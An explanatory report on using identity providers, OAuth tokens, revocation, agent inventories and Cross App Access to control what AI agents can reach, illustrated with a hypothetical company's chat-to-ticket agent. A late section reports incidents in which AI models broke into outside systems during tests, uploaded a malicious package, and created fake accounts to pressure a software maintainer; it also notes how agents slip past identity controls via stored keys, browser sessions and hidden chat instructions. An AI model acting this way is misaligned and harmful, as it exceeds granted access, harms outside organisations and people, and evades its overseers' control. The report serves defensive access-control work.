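# Identity providers as control points for what AI agents can reach

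## What an identity provider does when software asks for access

An identity provider (IdP) is the service that verifies who or what is asking for access to a company's applications and issues signed proof that those applications accept. Employees see it as the sign-in page that opens email, chat and payroll with a single login. Administrators use it to give new hires access and to remove access when someone leaves. Vendors have begun to sell versions of this service for AI agents, meaning software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools and applications. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, names Microsoft and Okta among these vendors. Companies that can already end a person's access in one place would like to do the same for an agent. Whether they can depends on how applications grant access to software, and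 the main standard for that dates from 2012.

A hypothetical company, Acme, runs an agent that reads messages in a chat service, picks out the ones that report a fault in Acme's product, and files a ticket for each in a ticketing tool. The chat service, the ticketing tool and Acme's identity provider come from three different outside vendors. When an Acme administrator decides that the agent must stop, all three vendors' systems have to act on the decision.

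### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, lists OpenID Connect as a standard for authentication and OAuth as a standard for authorization. When an agent works for a person, South explains, the service has to confirm that the agent is the software it claims to be, authenticate the user, and record what the user meant to delegate.

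An agent requests access using a non-human identity, which is an account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. Companies already have many of these. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in which they outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1. Most belong to ordinary programs that do the same thing every time. An agent's behavior varies, so proof of its identity is less informative than the same proof from a payroll script. It shows the application which program is calling but gives very little indication of what that program will try next.

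OAuth was created to replace the practice of people giving an application their password and letting it sign in as them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with that practice: the application stored the password, it got far more access than it needed, and the only way to shut out one application was to change the password, which shut out all of them. Under OAuth, the application instead receives an access token, a time-limited credential that it presents with each request.

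The standard has four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, here an Acme employee. The client is the software that requests access, here the agent. The resource server is the application or interface that holds the data and checks the token. The authorization server issues the token. The identity provider is not one of the four roles, but it can act as the authorization server. An application's vendor can also run its own authorization server, and Hardt leaves that choice open.

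### One request from sign-in to data

Suppose the chat vendor runs its own authorization server and uses Acme's identity provider only for sign-in. An employee sets up the agent to read chat on her behalf.

1. The agent sends the employee's browser to the chat vendor's authorization server and names the scope it wants. A scope is a named permission attached to a token, in this case reading chat messages.
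2. The authorization server passes the browser on to Acme's identity provider, which authenticates the employee and sends back signed proof of who she is.
3. The employee approves the request, and the authorization server returns the browser to the agent with an authorization code.
4. The agent authenticates itself to the authorization server and hands over the code. It gets back an access token and, usually, a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens.
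5. The agent presents the access token to the chat service's resource server, which validates it and returns the messages.
6. When the access token expires, the resource server rejects it. The agent takes the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token, with the same scope or a narrower one.

The ticket tool needs the whole sequence again, with its own authorization server and its own tokens.

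The identity provider is involved only at step 2 of this sequence. After that, the agent renews its token directly with the chat vendor. If Acme disables the employee's account on Monday, the agent could still be renewing its chat token on Tuesday unless the chat vendor learns of the change another way. When the identity provider is also the authorization server, it can refuse any renewal. South recommends that applications leave these decisions to a dedicated authorization server or identity provider, and thinks this works best inside one organisation. For applications from outside vendors, the main proposal is Cross App Access, in which the identity provider approves an application's or agent's access to another application.

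### Two token formats, and why a revocation may go unnoticed

The agent usually cannot read its own access token and does not need to, but it matters a good deal whether the resource server can.

A self-contained token carries the authorization data (whose access, which scopes, until when) and the authorization server's signature. The resource server checks the signature and expiry time locally, without contacting the authorization server. An opaque token is only a reference to data that the authorization server keeps, so the resource server has to look that data up. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised the lookup. The resource server sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is active. For an active token, the reply can also include its scopes, its expiry time and the client that requested it.

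Revocation means withdrawing a credential or permission before it expires. Suppose the chat vendor's authorization server issues a one-hour token at 9:00 and someone revokes it at 9:10. If the token is self-contained and the resource server checks it only locally, the agent can read messages until 10:00, because the check covers only the signature and expiry time, which are both still valid. If the token is opaque and the resource server looks it up on every request, the agent's next request after 9:10 fails. Because lookups add traffic, Richer allows the resource server to cache the answer for a while, but warns that a revoked token continues to work in the meantime. With a five-minute cache, the agent might keep reading until almost 9:15. Sensitive systems can turn the cache off and accept the extra load.

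In *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) draw the same contrast and describe two ways to handle revocation of self-contained tokens. The authorization server can notify the resource server of revocations through a private channel, though no standard for one existed in 2013. Alternatively, it can issue short-lived access tokens that the client must renew often, so that a refused renewal takes effect soon. The standard requires authorization servers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends that they support it for access tokens. A vendor can therefore comply in full by revoking the refresh token while the last access token keeps working until it expires.

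Access tokens are typically bearer tokens. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that anyone who possesses such a token can use it, and that the server cannot distinguish one permitted action from another. A stolen copy of the agent's chat token works as well as the original, and the resource server cannot determine whether the messages it returns are bug reports or salary negotiations.

### Whose authority the agent uses

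Acme has two proper ways to let its agent into the chat service. In on-behalf-of access, the agent acts for a named user and can reach no more than that user can. In the other mode, the agent acts under its own identity, with permissions an administrator set in advance and no user involved. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, matches each mode to an existing part of OAuth. On-behalf-of access uses the authorization-code sequence described above. Access under the agent's own identity uses the client credentials grant, in which the agent authenticates to the authorization server as itself and receives a token directly.

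A well-made on-behalf-of token identifies both the user and the agent, usually with the user in the *sub* field and the agent in the *act* field. The chat service's logs can then show that the agent read a message and which employee authorised it.

The choice of mode determines what an administrator has to switch off. If the employee leaves Acme, an agent that worked on her behalf should lose access when she does, but an agent with its own identity keeps running until someone remembers to switch it off. On-behalf-of access can also expose private information, because the agent uses one person's permissions but may share its output with many people. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent can look up salaries because the officer can, and it may then post them to people who aren't allowed to see them. Acme's agent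 could similarly copy a private message into a ticket that the whole support team reads.

Many deployments use neither mode. Some agents reuse the employee's own session, which South calls impersonation. The logs then record the agent's actions as the employee's, so nobody can later tell them apart. Other agents use an API key, a fixed secret that an application accepts from whoever presents it. Otsuka and colleagues quote figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

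### What OAuth's designers did not expect of a client

Hardt illustrates OAuth with a user who lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She approves the access herself, one client calls one service, and everyone knows what the client will do with the photos. Agents differ from this example in several ways.

AI agents keep working after the user has left. OAuth partly provides for this with refresh tokens, which let a client carry on while the user is away, but an agent may reach a step that the user never approved. South describes an agent that spends days or weeks bringing a new employee on board, ordering equipment and creating accounts, and then meets a signing bonus above the policy limit when nobody is at a browser to approve it. An existing protocol, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets the agent ask the identity provider for approval, and the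 identity provider then sends a prompt to the responsible person's phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with agents that work without pause. It probably suits an occasional request like the signing bonus but would fail for an agent that needs a decision every minute, if only because people who see that many prompts stop reading them.

Agents also chain calls across services. Each OAuth token covers one grant of access and cannot encode a ban on combining it with another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of permission to read documents and permission to send email, which are fairly harmless separately but together let an agent mail confidential files to an outsider. Acme's agent has a similar combination, since it can read chat and write to a tool that another company runs. The chain gets longer when the agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP),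 an open protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The agent authenticates to an MCP server, which then makes its own call to the ticket tool. As of late 2025, according to South, the protocol had not fully standardised how the server authenticates for that second call, and developers often built their own solutions.

Finally, agents delegate to other agents. If Acme's agent hands the job of writing tickets to a second agent, the second agent should get permission to write tickets but not to read chat. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that OAuth was never designed to handle such recursive delegation efficiently. Kalyanasundaram is more hopeful and points to token exchange, an OAuth extension that lets an agent trade its token for a narrower one to pass on. I think both are right, because the first claim is about OAuth's original design and the second is about an extension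 to it.

Token exchange makes it possible to issue a narrower token and to record each agent in the chain. But *Bounded Agents* stresses that recording the agents does not reduce their authority. The standard also has no method for calculating how much authority each agent should lose.

Withdrawing access also gets harder. Some newer token formats let an agent make a more restricted copy of its token and pass it on without contacting the issuer, and South sees no clear, immediate way to revoke those copies. Even a system that keeps a full record of who delegated to whom needs a rule for when an agent shared by several people loses its access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a scheme in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authorization to it remains valid.

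Researchers disagree about how much of this needs new foundations. Otsuka and colleagues want an identity system for agents designed from first principles. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, treats an agent as one more running program and combines existing standards to manage it. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes OAuth, has since adopted the draft, so companies like Acme can expect extensions of OAuth for the foreseeable future. Extending OAuth is a reasonable bet for controlling which applications an agent can get into, but it does much less to control what the agent does once inside.

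### Three conditions for control

An identity provider controls what an agent can reach when the agent needs a token that the provider issues or approves, the token expires soon or the provider can have it revoked, and the resource server enforces the provider's decision.

Software most often gets around the need for a token by using an API key. If an Acme developer creates a key in the ticket tool's settings page and pastes it into the agent's configuration, the identity provider has no part in the agent's access and may have no record of it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents because the keys are usually long-lived, hard to replace and carry no identity. Agents that operate a browser or a desktop also bypass the controls on tokens for programs, because they work through the screens that a signed-in person would use.

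Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. If a token lasts five minutes and the provider must approve each renewal, refusing the next one is enough for most purposes. Longer-lived tokens have to be revoked, but the standard revocation request is of little use to an identity provider. Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote it for a client giving up its own tokens, and the authorization server refuses requests to revoke a token it issued to another client. In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposes a request that an outside identity provider could send to a vendor's authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens, though the vendor still has to build support for it.

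The vendor also runs the resource server, which may check tokens only locally or cache the results of its lookups. Hardt left the interaction between the authorization server and the resource server out of the OAuth standard, so a customer cannot infer from "supports OAuth" how quickly an application will act on a revocation. Acme has to ask each vendor or test each application.

The conditions apply to each application separately. Suppose Acme's chat service accepts only five-minute tokens that the identity provider approves, while the ticket tool accepts the developer's API key. If an administrator disables the agent in the identity provider, the agent loses access to chat within five minutes. It can keep filing tickets based on messages it has already collected until someone finds the key and deletes it in the ticket tool.

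## Finding the agents and giving each one an identity

Someone at Acme has to learn that the developer's API key exists before they can delete it, and most companies have no list of agents to start from. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports on a Postman survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Postman sells tools for building APIs, the interfaces programs use to call one another. Fewer than a quarter of the companies in the survey keep a list of the agents they run, and 9% have a process for retiring one.

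Executives' confidence that they can see their agents depends heavily on the question. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) found that 90% of 292 executives were confident their company could see which AI tools were in use. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) found that only 47% of 306 security executives were confident they could identify every AI agent. Okta, which sells agent discovery, had the same research firm run both surveys about three months apart. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, since 52% of the 492 office workers in the earlier survey admitted using AI tools without approval. The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit security body, found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises in a January 2026 survey with 418 responses, paid for by Token Security, another vendor in this market.

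### Where to look

An inventory has to draw on several kinds of record, because each misses agents that another would catch.

Consent grants are the records an authorization server keeps when an employee approves an agent's request for access. If Acme's identity provider is the authorization server, an administrator can list the grants in one place. In the earlier example, the chat vendor ran its own authorization server, so the grant is listed in the vendor's administration pages, and Acme would have to check every other application in the same way. Okta's *Manage AI agents* describes a plugin that detects when an employee approves a new OAuth grant in a company-managed browser and reports it to the administrator, who then revokes the grant or registers the agent. Okta says this worked only in Chrome at launch in April 2026, but its *Give every AI agent an identity* now describes detection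 that extends to endpoints, meaning laptops and other machines. The plugin will presumably miss grants that employees approved before it was installed, so someone still has to review those by hand.

Old access grants are a security risk even if the agent that holds them never misbehaves. Okta describes an incident at a developer platform where an employee had connected a corporate account to an outside AI tool. Attackers compromised the tool and used the connection to get into the platform's internal systems, without exploiting any flaw in the platform's own software.

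Agents are easy to find when customers build them on a platform that keeps track of them. Salesforce Agentforce, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and ServiceNow all do this, and Okta can import those agents into its directory.

Agents that run on a user's own machine are harder to find. Okta (2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, which executes terminal commands and opens files. It needs no consent grant to read what is already on the disk. The best source for finding such agents is endpoint management software, which IT departments use to see and control what runs on company machines.

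Administrators can overlook an agent that runs under a service account, which is an account created for a program. If a developer replaces a nightly script with an agent that uses the same account, the directory looks the same as before. Some Microsoft applications have a similar problem because they ran agents on standard service principals, the ordinary accounts for software in Microsoft's identity provider, Entra, before Microsoft introduced a separate type for agents. Microsoft lists those older agents beside the new ones, but their accounts behave like any other program's.

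Stored keys turn up in code repositories, build systems, password vaults and the settings pages of applications. Scanning tools can search code for strings that look like keys. The application that issued a key may also show who created it and when a program last used it.

Monitoring activity will not find every agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, warns that dormant agents keep their credentials and access. An agent nobody has run since spring will not appear in this week's traffic, but its key will still be in a ticketing tool's settings. It therefore makes sense to search for credentials first, then for running software.

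### What to record, and who answers for the agent

The record should let an administrator who has never seen the agent switch it off at night. An entry for Acme's agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Files a ticket for each product fault reported in chat |
| Sponsor | Head of customer support |
| Technical owner | The developer who maintains it |
| Where it runs | A container in Acme's cloud account, using an outside company's model |
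| Whose authority it uses | One employee's in chat, its own in the ticket tool |
| What it can reach | Read chat messages, create tickets |
| Credentials | Refresh token from the chat vendor; API key in the ticket tool, with no expiry date |
| How to stop it | Revoke the grant at the chat vendor, delete the key in the ticket tool, shut down the container |
| Next review | In three months, or when the sponsor changes jobs |

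People are most tempted to leave the credentials row vague, but they need it to fill in the row about stopping the agent.

A sponsor is the person accountable for why an agent exists. The developer can say what the agent did but may not know whether customer support still needs it. If the agent suddenly reads ten times as many messages as usual, the sponsor may know that a product recall began that morning. Microsoft warns that without sponsors and owners, no human is accountable when an agent accumulates permissions or behaves oddly. The Cloud Security Alliance found that only 15% of organisations have defined owners for more than about three-quarters of their agents, in a survey published in April 2026 and commissioned by Zenity, an agent security vendor.

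Microsoft Entra will not create an agent identity without a sponsor, but the sponsor can be a group, in which case every member has a sponsor's rights. A group remains in place when one person leaves, but each member can assume that another is paying attention. If a user creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, that user automatically becomes the sponsor. In practice, this may be whichever developer happened to create the agent. Acme would do better to name one person and a deputy, with a group as a backup.

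Microsoft offers workflows for when an agent's sponsor leaves. They notify the sponsor's manager and cosponsors, and can transfer the role automatically. The agent then still has a sponsor on record, but the new sponsor has to find out what the agent is for.

### Registration in Okta and in Entra

Okta lists agents in Universal Directory alongside employees. According to Okta's *Add and register AI agents*, an administrator can either enter a custom-built agent by hand or import agents from an outside platform. The administrator can then add owners, credentials and connections to resources. The owner certifies the agent's purpose, approves the access it needs and monitors its compliance. Unlike Entra's sponsor, the owner is added after registration in these instructions.

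Okta begins to control an agent's access to applications when the agent gets its tokens or secrets through Okta and someone deletes the old key. Registering the agent does not by itself change how it gets into applications.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Entra for agents, is more elaborate and divides an agent's identity among four kinds of object. Two of them make sense only in terms of a tenant, which is one organisation's separate instance of Entra.

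- The agent identity blueprint is the template for a family of agents. It holds the credentials, and a policy applied to it covers every agent identity made from it.
- The blueprint principal represents the blueprint inside a particular tenant. It creates the agent identities there.
- The agent identity belongs to one agent. It can hold permissions of its own, and its name appears in the logs, but it has no credentials.
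- The agent user, which Microsoft calls an agent's user account, is optional. It gives an agent a mailbox, a calendar or a place in a Teams channel, for systems that insist on dealing with a user.

Suppose Acme makes one blueprint for fault-reporting agents and creates three agent identities from it, one for each product line. When the agent for the first product needs a token, its software authenticates to Entra with the blueprint's credential and specifies which agent identity to use. Entra issues a token in that identity's name, and the log lists that agent as the client. Acme can give the three agents different permissions without managing three separate secrets.

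The drawback of this design is that anyone who steals the blueprint's credential can obtain a token for any of the three identities and act with that identity's permissions. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) gives a limit of 250 agent identities per blueprint in each tenant. A blueprint can also serve several tenants, so if an outside vendor publishes one and its customers create agents from it, theft of the vendor's credential exposes agents at every customer.

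Microsoft therefore treats the number of blueprints as a security decision. If Acme puts two hundred agents under one blueprint, it has only one credential to guard, but a theft of that credential exposes every agent. With twenty blueprints of ten agents each, a stolen credential exposes only ten agents, but Acme has twenty credentials to guard. Microsoft advises using separate credentials for unrelated blueprints and keeping test separate from production. It would also be sensible not to put an agent that can read payroll under the same blueprint as chat bots. Control over agents can also lead to wider privileges. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* showed that an administrative role for agents could reach other accounts as well, until Microsoft fixed the problem.

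On this point Okta's model is simpler. The administrator adds credentials to each registered agent, so someone who steals one agent's credential gets access to only that agent, but there are more credentials to manage. Both products can also cover agents on other companies' systems. Okta imports agents from other companies' platforms, and Microsoft publishes instructions for connecting agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds and on n8n, an automation tool. A developer has to connect each of these agents to Entra, so the feature doesn't help with agents that nobody has found.

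Microsoft says that if an administrator deletes an agent identity that had a user account, the account stays in the tenant. It can no longer authenticate, but it doesn't show as disabled or deleted, and an administrator has to remove it by hand. Until then, an inventory that counts accounts will include an agent that no longer exists.

### Replacing stored secrets

An agent with its own directory entry can still authenticate with a secret that a developer pasted into a configuration file. Anyone who reads the file can use the secret until someone changes it. A workload credential avoids this problem because the program obtains it by proving where it is running and under what identity.

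SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for this, and SPIRE is a widely used program that implements it. If Acme runs its ticket agent in a container on its own cloud servers, the process goes as follows.

1. An administrator registers a name for the agent with Acme's SPIRE server, together with conditions. For example, the program must run on a particular group of machines, from a particular container image.
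2. Each machine runs a small helper program. The helper proves to the SPIRE server which machine it is on, often with a document that the cloud provider has signed. This is node attestation.
3. The ticket agent asks the helper for an identity, over a channel that exists only inside that machine. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system and the container software which program is calling, and compares the answer with the administrator's conditions. This is workload attestation.
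4. If everything matches, the agent receives a short-lived identity document that the SPIRE server has signed. It is either a certificate, which by default lasts an hour, or a token, which by default lasts five minutes.
5. The agent presents the document to another service, which checks the signature against the SPIRE server's public keys.
6. About halfway through the certificate's life, the helper fetches a new one. If the administrator has deleted the registration in the meantime, renewal fails and the agent's identity lapses when the current document expires.

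Nobody has to store or rotate anything, and a thief who copies the certificate and its private key has at most an hour to use them. But under the standard, attestation still succeeds when an agent follows hidden instructions in an outsider's chat message, because the program, the machine and the container image haven't changed. If one program runs forty agents, they also all get the same identity unless the developer separates them, because the operating system runs them as a single program.

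Many outside services will not accept a SPIFFE document directly. Workload identity federation, which the large cloud providers offer, lets a program exchange proof of its identity from one system for a token in another, without either side storing a shared secret. Suppose Acme's agent runs on Amazon's cloud and needs a token from Entra. An administrator first configures Entra to trust signed tokens from a named issuer about a named program. When the agent runs, it gets such a token from Amazon's cloud and sends it to Entra. Entra checks the signature against the issuer's public keys, compares the program's name with the administrator's setting, and returns a short-lived access token.

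Microsoft recommends certificates or managed identities for blueprints in production. A managed identity is a credential that Microsoft's cloud creates and renews for a program running there, so the developer never sees a secret. This makes the blueprint's credential harder to steal, but anyone who stole it would still reach every agent under the blueprint.

For services that accept only a user's consent or a fixed key, vendors offer token vaults, which keep the credentials outside the agent's code. AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* describes an agent that schedules meetings in a user's Google calendar. The user signs in to a web application and receives a token. The agent passes that token to the vault service, which checks it and gives the agent its own token, tied to that user. On the first request, the user also signs in to Google and approves access. The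 vault then stores Google's token under both the agent's and the user's identifiers, so neither another agent nor the same agent working for someone else can fetch it. On later requests, the agent gets Google's token from the vault without the user being prompted again, as long as the token remains valid.

The vault gives Acme a single place to refuse an agent's next request for a credential. The agent still receives the real Google token and sends it to Google itself, which is tolerable if the token is short-lived. A fixed API key is more of a problem, because an agent that has fetched it once could keep a copy. Okta offers a vault that also changes keys automatically where the application allows it, so old copies stop working.

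### How many organisations give agents their own identity

Survey estimates of the share range from a fifth to a third. Most of the surveys are by companies that sell a remedy, and several of the figures in circulation come from a single survey.

The 21.9% that Otsuka and colleagues quote comes from research by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents. Okta repeats the same survey result, rounded to 22%, and credits Gravitee in a footnote. Okta's product page also repeats it, as the share of organisations that "have identities tied to their agents". The 45.6% for shared API keys is Gravitee's too. According to the fuller wording in Shadow AI Watch, it covers keys that one agent uses to authenticate to another, so it is weaker evidence of how agents get into a chat service or a ticket tool. Gravitee's research had two samples, 750 executives and 919 people in a technical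 survey. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* adds that the polling firm Opinion Matters questioned the 750 executives in the United States and Britain in December 2025.

Three other surveys independently reach similar conclusions. Postman ran the largest, and it too has a relevant product to sell. Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, describes this product, Passport, which governs agents' access to APIs. The technology news outlet VentureBeat polled 107 companies with more than 100 employees in June 2026 for its own research series, and *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) summarises the results. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey that Aembit, a vendor of identity software for agents, paid for and helped to write.

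| Survey | Respondents | Commercial interest | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postman, in Pogorelec | Nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives | Sells a credential product | About a third give every agent its own identity; three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program |
| VentureBeat | 107 companies | News outlet's own research | 32% give each agent its own limited identity; 69% have agents that share credentials |
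| Gravitee | 750 executives, plus 919 in a technical survey | Sells agent management | 21.9% treat agents as independent identities |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 228 IT and security professionals | Aembit paid and co-wrote the questions | 52% use workload identities, 43% shared service accounts, 31% human identities |

These figures support only a rough statement. Even a perfectly random sample of 107 companies would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either side of the 32%. The Cloud Security Alliance's 52% doesn't measure how many agents have their own identities, because several programs can share one workload identity. The Alliance's categories also overlap, so one company may appear in all three.

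In Postman's data, companies that design their APIs before the software around them are more likely to list their agents, name owners and give each agent an identity. But they are also more likely to let agents share ordinary credentials, at 43.2% against 23.0% for other companies. Pogorelec attributes this to their running many more agents. A company that registers its agents well can still have more unregistered access than one that has barely started, which is a reason to count credentials as well as directory entries.

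### Access that never reaches the identity provider

A careful inventory will still find agents that the identity provider cannot switch off. The most familiar case is an agent that uses a fixed API key, like the key in Acme's ticket tool.

Accounts created inside an application are similar. An administrator of the ticket tool may use its settings page to add a user called "fault-bot" with its own password. The account never signs in through Acme's identity provider, so disabling the agent there doesn't stop the account from working. Connections between two vendors' products can also run for months on tokens that neither vendor checks with the customer's identity provider. Salesloft's customers learned this in 2025, when attackers stole tokens from its Drift chatbot.

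When an agent works through an employee's own browser session, the identity provider could end the session, but that would lock the employee out as well. Someone would also have to notice the agent first. In the survey that Aembit paid for, 68% of organisations said they could not clearly distinguish human activity from an agent's.

Personal agents are even harder for identity providers to reach. In December 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reported that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts the user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's competing agent, Muse, by 21 October.

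Acme's control over an agent depends on which account the employee connects. If she links a Dot to her work email, the connection needs a consent grant, which Acme can find, revoke or forbid in advance. If she forwards a customer list to her private email and links the Dot to that account, Acme's identity provider isn't involved, because the agent can read the list without requesting a token for an Acme system. Convenience encourages this. Among the workers in Okta's survey who used unapproved tools, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts. *Misplaced Trust*, from Dashlane, which sells password managers, describes employees who give agents access to work accounts without the IT department's knowledge.

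### Granted access and break-ins

All of these agents use access that someone gave them, even if that person had no authority to give it. But several incidents in 2026 involved models that nobody had given access.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta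 also hacked another company during testing*, August; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September).

An identity provider on the testers' side could have done little, because a program on a machine with an open internet connection can contact another company's server without asking its own company's identity provider for a token. The companies whose servers the model contacted could not have used a kill switch, an administrator's control that disables an agent's identity, because they had never registered the model. Their identity providers could help only where an intruder used an account that those providers managed. If a model signs in with a stolen employee password, for instance, the provider can demand a second proof of identity or end the session, provided that someone or something notices.

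An agent can also get around registration by opening its own account on a public website. A site that lets anyone sign up will usually let an agent sign up too, and the agent's owner has no administrative control over the account. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes how, in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm.

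### Controls that cover part of the gap

Network egress rules limit which outside addresses a machine may contact. In Anthropic's four cases, a working rule that blocked the internet would have kept the models away from the outside companies, however they interpreted their surroundings. Acme could allow its ticket agent to reach only the chat service, the ticket tool and the model provider. During Entra Agent ID's preview, Microsoft described network controls that log agents' traffic, restrict file transfers and block known malicious destinations. But once the ticket tool is on the allowed list, an address rule lets the agent's requests to it through whether they carry an approved token or the developer's forgotten key.

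Acme can use endpoint management to control agents on company laptops. It can block OpenClaw from starting, forbid browser extensions that act for the user, or stop employees from signing in to a personal Dot. It cannot do any of this on an employee's own phone.

The model provider can suspend the account an agent uses to access the model. An agent that depends on that model can no longer choose its next action, even if it holds an API key that Acme never found. The key still works for anyone else who has a copy, and the agent may resume if its software can switch to another company's model. Acme can close its own account with a provider, but if the account belongs to an employee, Acme can only report it and ask the provider to suspend it. If an agent runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its owner's hardware, there is no provider account to suspend.

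## Routing agents' connections through the identity provider

An address rule cannot distinguish an approved connection to the chat service from an unapproved one, because both go to the same address. The identity provider could distinguish them if it took part in granting access, but in ordinary OAuth it doesn't. When an employee connects Acme's agent to chat, she approves a direct link between the two applications, and Acme's identity provider records only her sign-in to the chat service. Jiquan Ngiam, who runs the gateway company MintMCP, says OAuth's designers had in mind a user dealing directly with an application, without an AI client in between, so he doesn't regard this as a failure of OAuth.

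Connecting applications by hand also requires many approvals. An IT engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes setting up Claude for 2,000 employees, who would have to make 14,000 separate approvals if each connected seven applications. Yoshiyuki Tabata and Yutaka Obuchi warn in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* that people who face constant prompts approve them blindly. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol say that security staff cannot enforce one policy when access depends on what each employee approved, and that an employee can link a personal account to a work tool.

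Cross App Access (XAA) gives the identity provider a role in granting access to agents. The agent and the chat service both already accept sign-ins from Acme's identity provider. Under XAA, the chat service also accepts the provider's signed statement that a particular agent may act for a particular employee. The agent exchanges this statement, called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), for an access token.

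*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) specifies the exchange in a draft adopted by the Internet Engineering Task Force's OAuth working group. Revision 04, dated 21 May 2026, was due to expire on 22 November, as these drafts routinely lapse after six months unless a new revision replaces them. Attesto Phoenix's software library documentation, *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)*, refers to a revision 06, so developers should check for newer text before building.

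### From sign-in to access token

The agent first needs separate registrations with the identity provider and the chat vendor's authorization server. An administrator at Acme configures the identity provider's relationship with the agent and with that server, both for sign-in and for these grants. The administrator also gives the agent permission to act for employees at the chat service, with a list of scopes. In this example, the permission covers the customer support group and allows the agent only to read messages.

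1. An employee signs in to the agent through Acme's identity provider. The agent receives an identity assertion, which is a signed statement of who she is. It may also receive a refresh token from the identity provider.
2. The agent authenticates itself to the identity provider, hands over the assertion and asks for an ID-JAG addressed to the chat vendor's authorization server. This is the token exchange.
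3. The identity provider confirms that it issued the assertion to this agent and not to some other application. It then checks the administrator's policy on whether this agent may act for this employee, at this application, with these scopes. It can approve fewer scopes than the agent requested. If the policy forbids the connection, the provider issues no ID-JAG and the agent has nothing to present.
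4. The agent takes the ID-JAG to the chat vendor's authorization server and authenticates there with a separate credential, the one from its registration with the vendor.
5. The authorization server verifies the provider's signature and the contents of the ID-JAG. It finds the employee's chat account, applies the vendor's own rules and issues an access token. If she has never used the chat service, the vendor may create an account for her at this point.
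6. The agent presents the access token with each request for messages, just as in ordinary OAuth.

The employee signs in once and sees no consent screen. This is convenient, but it removes her chance to refuse. Under XAA, an administrator decides for the whole support group, and if the group includes someone by mistake, the agent can read that person's chat without asking them.

### What the grant contains

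An ID-JAG consists of named fields, called claims, and the identity provider's signature over them. The chat vendor's authorization server checks the claims and the signature before it issues a token.

| Claim | In Acme's case | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (*iss*) | Acme's identity provider | Another company's provider vouching for Acme's employees |
| Subject (*sub*) | The employee | The agent getting a colleague's messages instead of hers |
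| Audience (*aud*) | The chat vendor's authorization server | A grant meant for another application working at the chat service |
| Client (*client_id*) | The agent, as registered with the chat vendor | A different application redeeming a copied grant |
| Scope (*scope*) | Reading messages | The agent getting permission to post or delete |
| Expiry (*exp*) | A few minutes after issue | Someone redeeming an old copy next week |

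An identity provider may serve thousands of companies, and two of them could each have a user with the same identifier. The vendor therefore has to check the subject together with the issuer and, where one issuer serves many customers, the tenant.

A separate label marks the token as an ID-JAG, so nobody can pass off an ordinary sign-in token as a grant. A unique number lets the vendor recognise a grant it has seen before. The agent can also ask the provider to tie the ID-JAG to a cryptographic key, so that a thief would need both to use the grant.

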